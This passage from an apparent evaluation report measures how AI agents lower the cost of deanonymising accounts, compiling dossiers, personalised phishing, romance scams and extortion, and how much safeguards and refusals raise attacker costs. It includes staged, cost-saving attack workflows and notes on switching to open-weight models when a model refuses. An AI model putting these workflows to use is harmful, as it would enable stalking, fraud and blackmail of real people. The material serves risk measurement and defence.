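|---|---|---|---|---|
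| 67% (Hacker News test) | 669 | 74 | 90% | $1.50 to $6 |
| 25% | 250 | 74 | 77% | $4 to $16 |
| 5% | 50 | 74 | 40% | $20 to $80 |
| 1% | 10 | 74 | 12% | $100 to $400 |

If the agent identified only 5% of accounts, each correct name would cost $20 at $1 a run and $80 at $4 a run. A blackmailer who gained $50 from each correct name would therefore make money at $1 a run and lose money at $4. An investigator who also succeeded 5% of the time would cost $2,000 per correct name. The cost uplift would still be 25 to 100, even though the break-even value would be 13 times as high as in the test.

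The number of wrong names is the least certain part of the table. Lermen and colleagues argue that their attacks would find a smaller share of real accounts, but that a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often on them. This is plausible, but every account in the Hacker News test had an owner the agent could in principle find. If the owner can't be found, an agent might give up or name someone similar. An evaluator should therefore include some accounts whose owners left no trace the agent could use, and count how often the agent still names someone.

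### Matching accounts in bulk

The agent starts a new web search for every target. For attackers with many targets, Lermen and colleagues built a second method that compares each target with a fixed set of candidates. In their main test, the attacker has someone's LinkedIn profile and wants to find what that person writes under a pseudonym. The test used 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts.

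The method has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model turns each account's posts into a short biography.
2. **Search.** Software converts each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the 100 accounts closest to the target.
3. **Reason.** A cheap model picks the most likely of the 100, or none, and a stronger model examines that one choice.
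4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model states how confident it is, and the attacker discards any match below a chosen threshold.

Using a cheap model to choose among the 100 candidates and an expensive one to check the chosen candidate saves a lot of money. The third stage also improves accuracy the most. At 99% precision, search alone found 4.4% of the targets, compared with 45.1% when the stronger model checked the matches and reasoned at length. The older matching software found 0.1%, and could only compare fixed attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages.

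Lengthy reasoning helped only when the attacker needed near certainty. With less reasoning, recall fell to 36% at 99% precision but stayed at about 55% at 90% precision. An attacker who can tolerate one wrong name in ten can therefore spend less on reasoning, and an evaluator who tested only the most expensive setting would overestimate that attacker's costs.

The first stage is mostly a fixed cost, because the attacker has to process all 89,000 accounts before he can look for anyone. If each account cost one cent to process (an invented price), he would spend $890. With 987 targets, that is about 90 cents a person, but a stalker with one target would pay the whole $890 to find that person, so he would do better with the agent. In another test on Reddit, the researchers improved calibration with a tournament, in which a model repeatedly judged which of two proposed matches was more plausible.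 The tournament also requires many targets, so it wouldn't help a stalker with only one.

A larger website makes each search only slightly less likely to succeed. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55% with 89,000. The researchers extrapolate that recall would be about 45% with a million accounts.

How much a person writes matters far more. In a test on film forums, the researchers split each Reddit user's posts into two accounts and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. If every attempt costs the same, each success in the second group costs about one-fifteenth as much. An attacker can see how much someone has posted before spending anything on them, so an average over all users overstates what a selective attacker would pay.

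Most of these tests share an unrealistic feature, which is that every target has a match among the candidates. A real target may have no account on the site at all. Lermen and colleagues show how this affects precision:

precision = mr / (mr + mw + (1 − m)f)

Here m is the share of targets who have a match. Among those targets, the attack picks the right account for a share r and the wrong account for a share w. It also wrongly picks an account for a share f of the targets who have no match. If r is 45%, w is 0.5% and f is 1%, precision is 99% when every target has a match, but only 31% when one target in 100 does.

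The attacker can restore precision by raising his confidence threshold, though he will then find fewer people. The researchers estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the attack could still find about 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. The attacker would have to search for about 111,000 targets for each person he found, which would cost him about $1,100 even at a cent per search. An evaluator should therefore not assume that every target has a match.

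### An agent against private investigators

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) directly compared an AI agent with three private investigators, whom they hired at an average of $72 an hour. They gave the agent and the investigators the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as family, romantic relationships and where the volunteers lived. The investigators could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services.

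Antipov (2026) gives the detailed results in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. The investigators took about four hours and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16, about an eighteenth of the cost. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78% correctly. There were 12 or 13 questions per volunteer, so if each investigation covered one person, the costs were as follows.

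| | Cost per volunteer | Correct answers | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% | $41 |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | 55% | $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | $7.10 |

The cost uplift is 18 at the smaller budget but only about 6 at the larger one, because the agent answers the easy questions first. The additional answers cost about $19 each, still less than half the average cost of an investigator's answer. The figure of 18 applies to an attacker who would be satisfied with what a detective could find in four hours. An attacker who wants as much as possible can spend the extra $54 on answers that a detective might not find at all, since the agent correctly answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. An evaluator who tests a model at several budgets can report both figures and see where further spending stops being worthwhile.

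The $284 is almost exactly four hours at $72 an hour, so it seems to leave out the cost of the investigators' databases. A client would probably have to pay for those too, which would change the uplift. Because the investigators could use AI, the comparison shows only the effect of removing the human. The uplift might have been larger if the investigators had worked without AI.

Other features of the study probably exaggerate the uplift. The investigators could not interview anyone, visit places, or use some offline sources. On an ordinary job, one phone call to a neighbour might answer a question that takes hours to answer online. The $16 also does not seem to include the work of designing the agent, which Paleka and colleagues have not released. And for an attacker who already does his own research and values his time at $25 an hour, four hours of work would cost only $100. If he were as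 good as the professionals, his uplift would be about 6 even at the smaller budget.

The study had only seven volunteers, so one or two with unusually many traces online could have changed the scores considerably. The 88 questions are also not independent, because someone whose relatives post family photos is easy to research on many points at once. A larger study would probably still find the agent much cheaper, but the exact figure of 18 might change.

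### Full dossiers

In a larger part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, starting from each person's name and enough detail to distinguish them from others with the same name. It used public sources and commercial databases, including services that search leaked data. The average dossier contained 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The 89 volunteers who read their dossiers in full and completed a questionnaire rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average.

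The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier. At the investigators' rate, that time would cost about $2,200, or 22 times as much as the dossier, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet. The volunteers' estimate is weaker evidence than the comparison with investigators, because most volunteers have presumably never investigated anyone and it is hard to judge how long it would take to find a fact that you already know. About 12% of the volunteers doubted that a specialist could have compiled their dossier at all.

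A few dossiers contained what a blackmailer or stalker would look for. In one, the agent worked out that two of a volunteer's relationships had overlapped. The volunteer confirmed the affair, which they thought they had hidden well. Another volunteer's dossier included their home address, which they believed appeared nowhere online. Paleka and colleagues describe such finds as occasional, and the cost of blackmail depends on how often they occur. If, hypothetically, one dossier in 20 contained a secret worth money, a blackmailer would spend an average of $2,000 on dossiers to find each secret.

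A blackmailer could reduce this cost by working in stages. Suppose he first spent $16 on each person and bought full dossiers only on the most promising fifth. For 100 people, he would spend $1,600 and then $2,000, a total of $3,600 instead of $10,000. Even if he missed two of the five secrets this way, each of the three he found would cost him $1,200. An evaluator who multiplied the price of a dossier by the number of targets would overestimate what such an attacker would spend.

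The attacker would also have to find the secret in the dossier. Reading its 12,800 words at 250 words a minute takes 51 minutes, which costs $21 at $25 an hour. That adds about a fifth to the price of a dossier, unless he has another model pick out the useful parts.

### What counts as a fact

Chen and colleagues' agent is much cheaper. It produced a profile of 96 facts for less than $3, or at most 3.4 cents per correct fact. Paleka and colleagues' agent cost nearly 70 times as much per correct answer, even at its smaller budget. Chen and colleagues report in their summary that their agent took under ten minutes, about half the time it took in the comparison with human experts. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, who can do something else while the agent runs.

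The two figures measure different things because Chen and colleagues' agent could collect any facts about academics, while the other agent had to answer specific questions about people's private lives. A list of the nurse's qualifications would not help a fraudster who needs the name of her childhood street.

It would help to measure the cost of finding different kinds of facts separately. Chen and colleagues distinguish facts that a search engine finds directly, facts that a reader can infer from a single source, and facts that someone can learn only by combining several sources. They illustrate the last kind with a student who posts a conference's acceptance email with the name covered and calls it their first paper. Another post mentions good food near campus, and the platform displays the city. An attacker can look for the university in the conference's public list of papers and may find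 the student's name there.

Each of those sources looks harmless by itself. A person can make the same connection, but only after reading many irrelevant posts to find the two that matter, so the model's advantage is probably largest for facts of this kind. If most of the 96 facts in a profile are job titles and email addresses, the average cost per fact is a poor measure of how much the model helps with the rest.

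### Comparing the studies

The experiments start from different information and measure success in different ways.

| Study | Starting information | Measure of success | Costs counted | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Posts from a pseudonymous account | Personal attributes that human judges accept | Cost and time of profiling | Human profilers |
| Lermen and colleagues, agent | Summary of a pseudonymous account | Correct name | Cost of running the agent | Estimated hours of an investigator's work |
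| Paleka and colleagues, questions | Name and identifying details | Correct answers to set questions | Cost of running the agent, investigators' fees | Three private investigators |
| Paleka and colleagues, dossiers | Name and identifying details | Volunteers' ratings of accuracy | Cost of running the agent | Volunteers' estimates of human hours |
| Chen and colleagues | Full name and affiliation | Number, accuracy and sensitivity of facts | Model fees | Human experts |

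Averaging the uplifts from these studies would make no sense, because two of the tasks begin with a pseudonym and three with a name, so they cover different steps of an attack. All of the studies also use people as the baseline. That is probably the right comparison for finding the owner of a pseudonymous account, but it is the wrong one for finding a home address in a country with cheap lookup services, as the previous section explained.

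None of the tasks includes contacting the victim or getting money from them, so each uplift is the factor k in the bottleneck formula for only some of an attack's steps. In the blackmailer's cost sheet, making research 18 times cheaper, the same saving Paleka and colleagues found, made the whole attack only four times cheaper.

An evaluator can combine the studies to estimate the cost of a longer attack. Suppose the blackmailer pays $2 per account to look for the owners of 1,000 pseudonymous accounts, and the agent correctly identifies 5% of them. He gets 50 correct names and 74 wrong ones, as in the earlier table. He then spends $16 researching each of the 124 people. The total is $3,984, or about $80 for each person correctly identified and researched. If he instead hired investigators at $100 per account and $284 per person, with the same rates of success and error, he would pay about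 $2,700 per person correctly identified and researched. The uplift for the two steps together is 34.

### Who pays for a wrong name

In that example, the blackmailer spends $1,184 on researching the wrong people. Suppose a search costs c and the attacker spends d on following up each name it produces, whether or not the name is correct. Then

cost per success = c / recall + d / precision

Low recall raises the cost of searching, and low precision raises the cost of the follow-up. With $2 for the search and $16 for the follow-up, the cost is about $21 at the success rates of the Hacker News test, and most of this is follow-up. If the agent identifies only 5% of accounts, the search and the follow-up cost about $40 each. The follow-up can also reveal that the agent named the wrong person, for instance if that person has never owned a dog. The blackmailer then loses $16 but avoids threatening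 someone who has nothing to hide and good reason to call the police.

The formula also shows how certain an attacker will want to be of a match before following it up. In the LinkedIn test, the model found 54.2% of targets at 90% precision and 45.1% at 99% when it reasoned at length. If a search costs $1 at either setting, the 99% setting is cheaper per success only when following up a name costs more than about $3.70. It would therefore be cheaper for a blackmailer who spends $16 on each name.

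A harasser who posts the name online spends almost nothing on follow-up, so the looser setting suits him better. For every 1,000 targets, it gives him 91 more correct names and 56 more wrong ones. The wrong names harm the people named, not him. If he mistakes one of the nurse's colleagues for the author of the forum posts, the colleague will receive the abuse, and the harasser may never learn of his mistake. A fraudster, by contrast, bears the consequences of his own errors. If he gives the bank the wrong name for a customer's dog, he fails the security question and the customer loses nothing.

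Dossiers on the right person contain errors too. According to Antipov, nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one in theirs. A closer check of the dossiers on 20 people found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. 爱范儿 adds that 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm. If we guess that a dossier makes one claim every 25 words, it contains about 500 claims. About 15 of them would be false, and about two of those could cause serious harm.

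Some of the errors were harmless, such as when the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. But it also wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. An attacker who only wants to hurt someone has no reason to pay to check such a claim, and readers who recognise the rest of the dossier as true are likely to believe the false claim too.

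The cost per success does not include harm to people whom an attacker names by mistake, so an evaluator should also report the number of people wrongly named for each success. In the Hacker News test, the agent named one person wrongly for every nine it named correctly. If it could identify only 5% of accounts and made errors at the same rate, it would name three people wrongly for every two it named correctly.

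## Measuring what it costs a model to deceive people with their own data

A fraudster who knows where the nurse works can't earn anything from it until she clicks a link, answers a message or sends money. Experiments suggest that a model can use what it has found out about her to write to her for a few cents. Researchers can't ethically steal from people, so they have rarely measured whether people go on to lose money, and most of the available figures are costs per click or per conversation.

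### Four kinds of phishing email

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., USENIX Security 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They started with only email addresses. By searching the web for each address, they found public information on 4,010 people. The rest could receive only generic messages.

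To personalise each email, software downloaded the first five search results for the recipient's address. One model extracted facts about the person, and another turned them into a profile. A third model chose a plausible sender, such as a conference organiser, and a fine-tuned copy of that third model wrote the message. These were small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's supervision. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 emails by hand, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing.

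| Message | Delivered | Clicks | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The researchers give 10.0% for the third row because they divided by the number of emails sent. The two generic messages together got 3.9%. The model's generic email did no better than the human-written one, so the gain seems to have come from the personal details rather than better prose.

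All these rates are probably lower than a real attacker would get, because a week before the first email the university told its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and that they should delete anything suspicious. An earlier experiment that the researchers cite found more clicks among people who had received no such warning. The advantage over generic phishing is less certain, because the human-written generic email resembled those in the university's 2024 exercises, which got 5.3% and 7.0%, and staff may have learned to recognise that trick.

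The university also put the sending server on its spam filter's list of trusted senders. This may have mattered little, since when the researchers exposed the university's security systems to the attack, the systems flagged only one of 3,949 emails. But a criminal who sent millions of such emails would give filters much more data to learn from.

### The price of an extra click

Czybik and colleagues estimate that personalising an email cost about $0.03. They spent $20 on searches and used a graphics processor for 50.5 hours, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of about $120 across 4,010 emails. They also state a budget of $150 for the 3,310 people who were to receive these emails, or about $0.045 each. The lower figure is more credible because they show how they calculated it. Neither figure includes the time they spent building the software or reading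 every email before it went out.

Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,000 people and can send each of them one email. Sending costs the same whatever the message, and a person charges $10 to research and write each email.

| Message | Cost of writing | Clicks | Cost per extra click, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | almost nothing | 39 | |
| Personalised by models | $30 | 100 | $0.49 |
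| Personalised by a person | $10,000 | 242 | $70 |

The models bring in 61 more clicks for $30. The person brings in another 142 but costs $9,970 more, so hiring him pays only if a click is worth more than about $70. An attacker who could always find more addresses would compare average costs instead, which are 30 cents a click for the models and $41 for the person.

The 49-cent estimate is slightly too low because it compares different groups of people. Most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information, who were less likely to click on anything. Among people with public information, 32 of 547 (5.9%) clicked on a generic email. Using that rate as the baseline, an extra click costs about 66 cents, or about $1 if each email costs 4.5 cents.

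The researchers also divided people into three groups by the length of the profile the models had written about them. Surprisingly, personalised emails worked better on the people with the shortest profiles than on those with the longest. In the group with the shortest profiles, 12.7% clicked on a personalised email and 5.5% on a generic one, so an extra click cost about 42 cents. In the group with the longest profiles, the rates were 6.3% and 5.5%, and an extra click cost over $3. Each comparison uses fewer than 200 generic emails, so the exact costs are unreliable, but the drop from 12.7% to 6.3% is too large to be chance.

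Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material about a person, they paraphrased more and strayed further from that person's interests. People with a large public presence may also have learned to ignore unsolicited invitations because they get more of them. Either way, an attacker could save money by skipping them. The nurse, who has left few traces online, may be a better target for this kind of email than a well-known professor.

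The $70 threshold depends heavily on what the person charges. At seven minutes an email, $10 an email is about $86 an hour. At $25 an hour, each email costs $2.92 and the threshold falls to about $20 a click. The person's click rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only 99 emails. The true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 34%, which would put the $70 threshold between about $40 and $145.

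If one click in 20 leads to a theft, each theft must bring in $1,400 to cover a cost of $70 per click. Even at $20 per click, it must bring in about $400, twice the median loss in the 2007 survey of phishing victims. Human effort is therefore still worth paying for to redirect a company's payments, but not to empty an ordinary person's account.

Other experiments suggest a cost of a few cents per message. Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents to research each person and write the email with commercial models. They add a cent per email for the sender's domain name, because filters tend to flag a new domain after about 100 emails and a replacement costs about $1. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that 10 to 15 Instagram posts per person were sufficient. If a model used 1,000 tokens to read each post and its picture, and 500 to write the email, the total would be about two cents at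 $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

### Why half the recipients clicked in another experiment

Heiding and colleagues report far higher click rates. Generic emails got 12%, emails from human experts and from the AI tool each got 54%, and AI emails that people had checked and corrected got 56%.

The researchers recruited their 101 volunteers through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offered each $5, and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails". Participants also stated their university and field of work, which helped the tool find the right person and choose a subject. The German employees had not volunteered or given the attacker any information, and they had just read a warning about phishing.

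The generic emails allow a rough estimate of how much these differences matter. Volunteers clicked on them about three times as often as the employees did, though the messages were not the same. Volunteers clicked on personalised AI emails about five times as often. If the setting accounts for a factor of three in both cases, a factor of 1.8 remains unexplained. Better models are a likely explanation, since Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But only three of the 26 volunteers who received generic emails clicked, so the true rate could be anything from 4% to 29%, and the setting might explain all of the difference or much less of it.

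The experiments also got different results when they compared phishing emails written by people and by models, but their human baselines were different. Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote a single email about research opportunities for students, sent it to all 24 people in their group, and did as well as the models. The German researcher read about each recipient separately and got more than twice as many clicks as the model. Nobody has yet compared a leading model with a person who does the same research on each recipient.

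To predict clicks among the general public, an evaluator should therefore start from the field study's rates and adjust them upwards to account for the warning. The volunteers' rates are more useful for comparing messages.

### The claim of fifty times more profit

Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. In slightly simplified form, their formula is

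profit per email = (chance of a click × chance that a click pays × payoff) − (wage × time) − fees

They calculate the profit per hour by dividing this by the time each email takes. Because they subtract the wage an attacker could earn in an ordinary job, phishing counts as profitable only if it pays better than that job.

| Assumption | Human expert | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 54.2% | 53.8% |
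| Time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Fees per email | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Payoff from a success | $136 | $136 |
| Chance that a click pays | 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9% | 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9% |
| Hourly wage | $34.55 (U.S.) or $2.25 (world) | $34.55 (U.S.) or $2.25 (world) |

At the world wage and the middle chance of payment, the expert makes $1.20 an hour and the tool makes $98, which is 82 times as much. At the highest chance of payment, the expert makes $9.40 and the tool makes $341.90, which is 36 times as much. The claimed ratio of 50 lies between these two. In the other four combinations of wage and chance of payment, the expert loses money, so the ratio is not meaningful.

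These ratios are unstable because the expert earns only slightly more than the wage, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. Before the wage is subtracted, the tool earns about 29 times as much per hour as the expert in both cases, which is close to the ratio of 30 minutes to one minute. The clicks, the payoff and the chance of payment are the same or nearly the same for both methods, so the claim of higher profit comes almost entirely from the assumption about time.

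That assumption does not fit the experiment. The calculation assumes the expert spends 30 minutes on each recipient, but all 24 recipients got the same email. Thirty minutes is a fair estimate for tailoring an email to one person, since the researchers took about 34 minutes when they tried to match the tool's work by hand. But 30 minutes spent on one shared email would be 75 seconds per recipient. This difference affects the cost per click.

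| Method | At $2.25 an hour | At $34.55 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, 30 minutes for each recipient | $2.09 | $31.90 |
| Expert, 30 minutes for an email to 24 people | $0.10 | $1.35 |
| AI tool, 1 minute for each recipient | $0.16 | $1.16 |

Compared with the first row, the tool has a cost uplift of 13 or 27, depending on the wage. Compared with the second, it has almost no advantage at the American wage and costs more at the world wage. Heiding and colleagues rightly say that the shared email worked because everyone in the group was a student or researcher, and that it would do badly with a more varied audience. The uplift therefore depends on how many people one human-written email can suit, which may be hundreds for a list of students but is only one for a message about the nurse's shifts.

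The same problem affects the generic emails. The calculation counts 15 minutes for each recipient, but a real spammer spends that time once and sends the same email to millions of people.

The chance that a click earns the attacker money is a guess. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they used marketing figures for how often visitors to legitimate websites become customers, which are lowest for real estate and highest for food and drink. Records of the Storm botnet suggest that the true range could be wider. One visitor in 376 (0.27%) tried to buy pills from its pharmacy, and about 8% of those who followed links in its fake greeting cards ran the program, though neither rate measures stolen money.

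This guess determines how many targets the attacker needs. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building their tool would take a programmer 260 hours and cost $16,120. They calculate how many people an attacker at the world wage must email to recover that cost. The last column shows the same calculation with the field study's click rate of 10%.

| Share of clicks that pay | Audience needed if 54% click | Audience needed if 10% click |
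|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | about 16,300 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | about 69,500 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | no audience is large enough |

In the last cell, the attacker loses just over half a cent per email, before counting the cost of the tool. But that figure includes nearly four cents for a minute of human time on each AI email, which a fully automated tool might not need. Without that expense, the attacker would make about three cents per email and need to reach roughly half a million people to recover the cost of the tool.

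Heiding and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the time it takes to turn a click into money. At the world wage and the middle chance of payment, a success costs $89 with the expert who writes to each person separately and $7 with the tool. If cashing out costs another $30 per victim (an invented figure), the totals rise to $119 and $37, and the uplift falls from 13 to about 3.

### Scams that take weeks

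Unlike phishing emails, some frauds depend on weeks of conversation. In romance-baiting, scammers befriend or court someone online and then persuade them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them human trafficking victims forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and built their trust. The other 13% did everything else, including management, money laundering and the final persuasion to invest.

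All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish or draft replies. None described a scam that ran without human operators. The insiders said the main obstacle to this was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model from a paid provider.

A simulated conversation about garden furniture costs only 1.5 cents, but a long relationship requires far more text, and the model has to reread its instructions and the recent history before each reply. Suppose a gang spends $10 a day on a worker who keeps up 20 conversations, or 50 cents per conversation. A model that sends 100 short messages a day in one conversation and rereads 5,000 tokens before each message costs about 66 cents at $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At a tenth of those prices, it costs less than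 seven cents. These figures are invented, but they show how a fall in prices over a year or so could reverse the comparison. The result also depends on the full cost of the gang's workers, including guards, food and bribes.

Cutting the cost of conversation by 90% would cut the cost of the whole scam by less than 90%. If every member of staff in the Myanmar division cost the same and staff were the only expense, conversation would account for 87% of the total. Making conversation ten times cheaper would then reduce the total by a factor of 4.6, and making it free would reduce the total by a factor of 7.7. Managers probably cost more than trafficked workers, which would lower both factors, but replacing the workers would also save some of the cost of running a guarded compound, which would raise them.

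A model might also persuade more people. Gressel and colleagues tested this with 22 volunteers, who each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days and believed that both were human. One partner was a person with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an agent that ran mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It waited before replying, made small typing errors, and restarted the conversation after long silences. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the person persuaded four (18%).

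The difference is only six people, and the two partners recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity. The human partners also had much less practice than someone who has done this for months. The researchers told volunteers to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment could not measure how many people would have stopped replying. Agreeing to install a free app is a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings.

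The volunteers' behaviour suggests why the agent did better. They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and several described it as a good listener or unusually caring. A worker handling dozens of conversations can't give each person that much attention, but a model can for the price of the extra tokens. Lower cost may therefore explain some of the gain in persuasion.

If the gain carried over to real payments, 2.5 times as many victims would reach the final stage, which gangs leave to senior staff because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. If the cost of everything except conversation grew in proportion to the number of victims, the cost uplift for the whole scam would be about 6. It would be nearly 12 (4.6 times 2.5) only if the same senior staff could handle all the extra victims at no extra cost.

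Simulations can't replace this kind of experiment, because whoever designs the simulated victims largely decides how often they pay. In Squire's furniture scam, a "credulous" simulated buyer paid in 89% of the conversations in which the model acting as seller took part. At 1.5 cents a conversation, each $70 payment from this buyer cost the seller about two cents. No real scammer could expect that, since real buyers can ask a friend, look up the seller or lose interest.

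A simulation can measure how many tokens a scam uses, how long a model stays in character, and how the cost differs between models. But it compresses months into minutes, so it can easily miss what happens when a victim wants a video call or has second thoughts overnight. An evaluator should estimate the cost per success using the cost of a conversation from the simulation and the payment rate from real cases, and report a range if that rate is unknown.

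### Extortion from stolen data

The attacks described so far depend on the victim believing a lie, but an extortionist can use the truth if he finds something the victim would pay to hide. Carlini and colleagues consider an attacker who has already broken into someone's computer. People with good backups can refuse to pay a ransomware gang, so many gangs also threaten to publish what they have copied, often gigabytes of material they have barely looked at. A model could read all of it and choose the most effective threat for each victim.

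Using a model to read victims' files raises the value of a successful attack as well as lowering the cost of an attempt. In an invented example, 3% of victims pay $300 to recover their files, so each infected computer is worth $9 on average. A model then reads the files on every computer for $1 each. It finds a secret on one computer in 50, and half of those victims pay $2,000 to keep it hidden, which adds an average of $20 per computer. In such a case, the cost uplift would leave out most of the change, because the attacker gains mainly from larger payments. An evaluator should therefore estimate what a model adds to the value of a success whenever the model can choose among several ways to exploit the same victim.

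In the experiments on Enron's emails, nearly a third of the passwords that the ordinary scanner reported were wrong, compared with fewer than 5% of the model's. Using the model is justified if a password is worth at least 40 cents, or a credit card number at least $4.48, assuming that weeding out these errors costs nothing.

If a person instead checks the results, at a minute each and $25 an hour, the checking costs far more than the scanner and more than the model.

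| | Scanner | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $1.50 | $60 to $100 |
| Results to check | about 430 | about 630 |
| Cost of checking | $179 | $263 |
| Correct passwords | 300 | 600 |
| Cost per correct password | $0.60 | $0.54 to $0.61 |

Before the cost of checking passwords is counted, the scanner is at least 20 times cheaper per password than the model. Once it is counted, the two cost about the same per password, and the model finds twice as many. If an attacker could test passwords automatically, the difference in cost would be closer to the original one, so an evaluator needs to know how the attacker would check them.

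Errors do more harm to a blackmailer than to an attacker who breaks into computers. Carlini and colleagues argue that if 10% of a model's attempts fail because the flaw does not exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This is reasonable for a program that tries to break into a computer and then moves on. But a blackmailer who accuses someone of an affair that never happened also spends time on the threat and gives an angry person a reason to go to the police. He will want to check each secret before using it, which may mean reading a long email exchange.

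A blackmailer can reduce the cost of finding secrets by using two models. The only model that could reliably spot the affair at Enron would have cost several thousand dollars to run on everyone's mail. Suppose it cost $3,000, and a model at a hundredth of the price first picked out the most promising tenth of the mailboxes. The first pass would cost $30 and the second $300, for a total of $330. If the cheaper model overlooked the right mailbox, the blackmailer would spend that money and find nothing. An evaluator who tested each model separately would conclude that one was too weak and the other too expensive, so the test should include the combination.

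## Measuring what safeguards add to the attacker's cost

Developers usually judge a safeguard by how often it works, for instance by the share of harmful requests a model refuses. To compare a safeguard with the attacks it is meant to stop, an evaluator needs the same unit for both, and so has to measure how much the safeguard raises the attacker's cost per success. An attacker who finds one method blocked will look for another, so the increase depends largely on what the next-best method costs.

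### The cheapest remaining route

For a safeguard on a model, the calculation is

value of the safeguard = cost per success by the cheapest remaining route − cost per success with the unguarded model

The remaining routes include other models, paid services, human labour and the guarded model itself, which may still help some of the time. If the result is negative, the safeguard adds nothing to the attacker's cost, because the attacker would have used the cheaper route anyway.

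To use invented figures, suppose the model that identifies the owners of forum accounts for $2 each now refuses nine requests in ten, and a refused request costs the blackmailer as much as a completed one. He could also use an open-weight model, which costs more per account and identifies fewer owners.

| Route | Cost per account | Owners correctly named | Cost per correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
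| Best model without safeguards | $2 | 60% | $3.33 |
| Best model with safeguards | $2 | 6% | $33.33 |
| Open-weight model | $3 | 40% | $7.50 |
| Investigator | $100 | 60% | $167 |

The safeguard adds $4.17 to the cost of each correct name, but would add $30 if the open-weight model were not available. Even if the developer made the best model refuse every request, the $4.17 would not change, because the blackmailer has already switched to the open-weight model. If that model became 56% cheaper to run, the safeguard would add nothing.

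The blackmailer in the cost sheet needs five correct names for each payment, so the safeguard adds about $21 to his $254 cost per success, or 8%, plus the cost of choosing more accounts. A blackmailer who does not know how to run an open-weight model still faces the full $30 per name, so an evaluator should report a value for each kind of attacker.

### What refusals cost an attacker

Chen and colleagues asked several models to profile the 30 computer scientists in their study, with and without web search.

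| Model | Refusals without search | Facts correct without search | Refusals with search | Facts correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (with reasoning when searching) | 70% | 7% | 0% | 4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The models refused only when they had almost nothing to reveal. Once they could search, they never refused, and one was accurate enough to be useful to an attacker, who needs only one such model. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may refuse more often.

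Whether a model refused also depended on the product it ran in. Google's "deep research" service, which searches at length and writes a report, refused every request when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same model refused 3% of the time in the researchers' own agent, where GPT-4o refused 30% of the time.

An evaluator needs to know how much a refused run costs to work out how much refusals add to the attacker's cost. If a refused run costs as much as a completed one, a 30% refusal rate raises the cost per success by 43%. But a model may refuse after reading very little, and the run would then cost less. If a safeguard refused 90% of requests and each refusal cost the blackmailer two cents, 100 accounts would cost him $21.80 and yield six names, or $3.63 each. That is only 30 cents more per name than without the safeguard, provided he could find more accounts for free. A stalker with one target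 couldn't move on to other accounts, so he would usually fail.

Evaluators should also count refusals separately from failures. Lermen and colleagues combined the two in their test on scientists, so their results can't show how many more people the agent would have identified without its safeguards.

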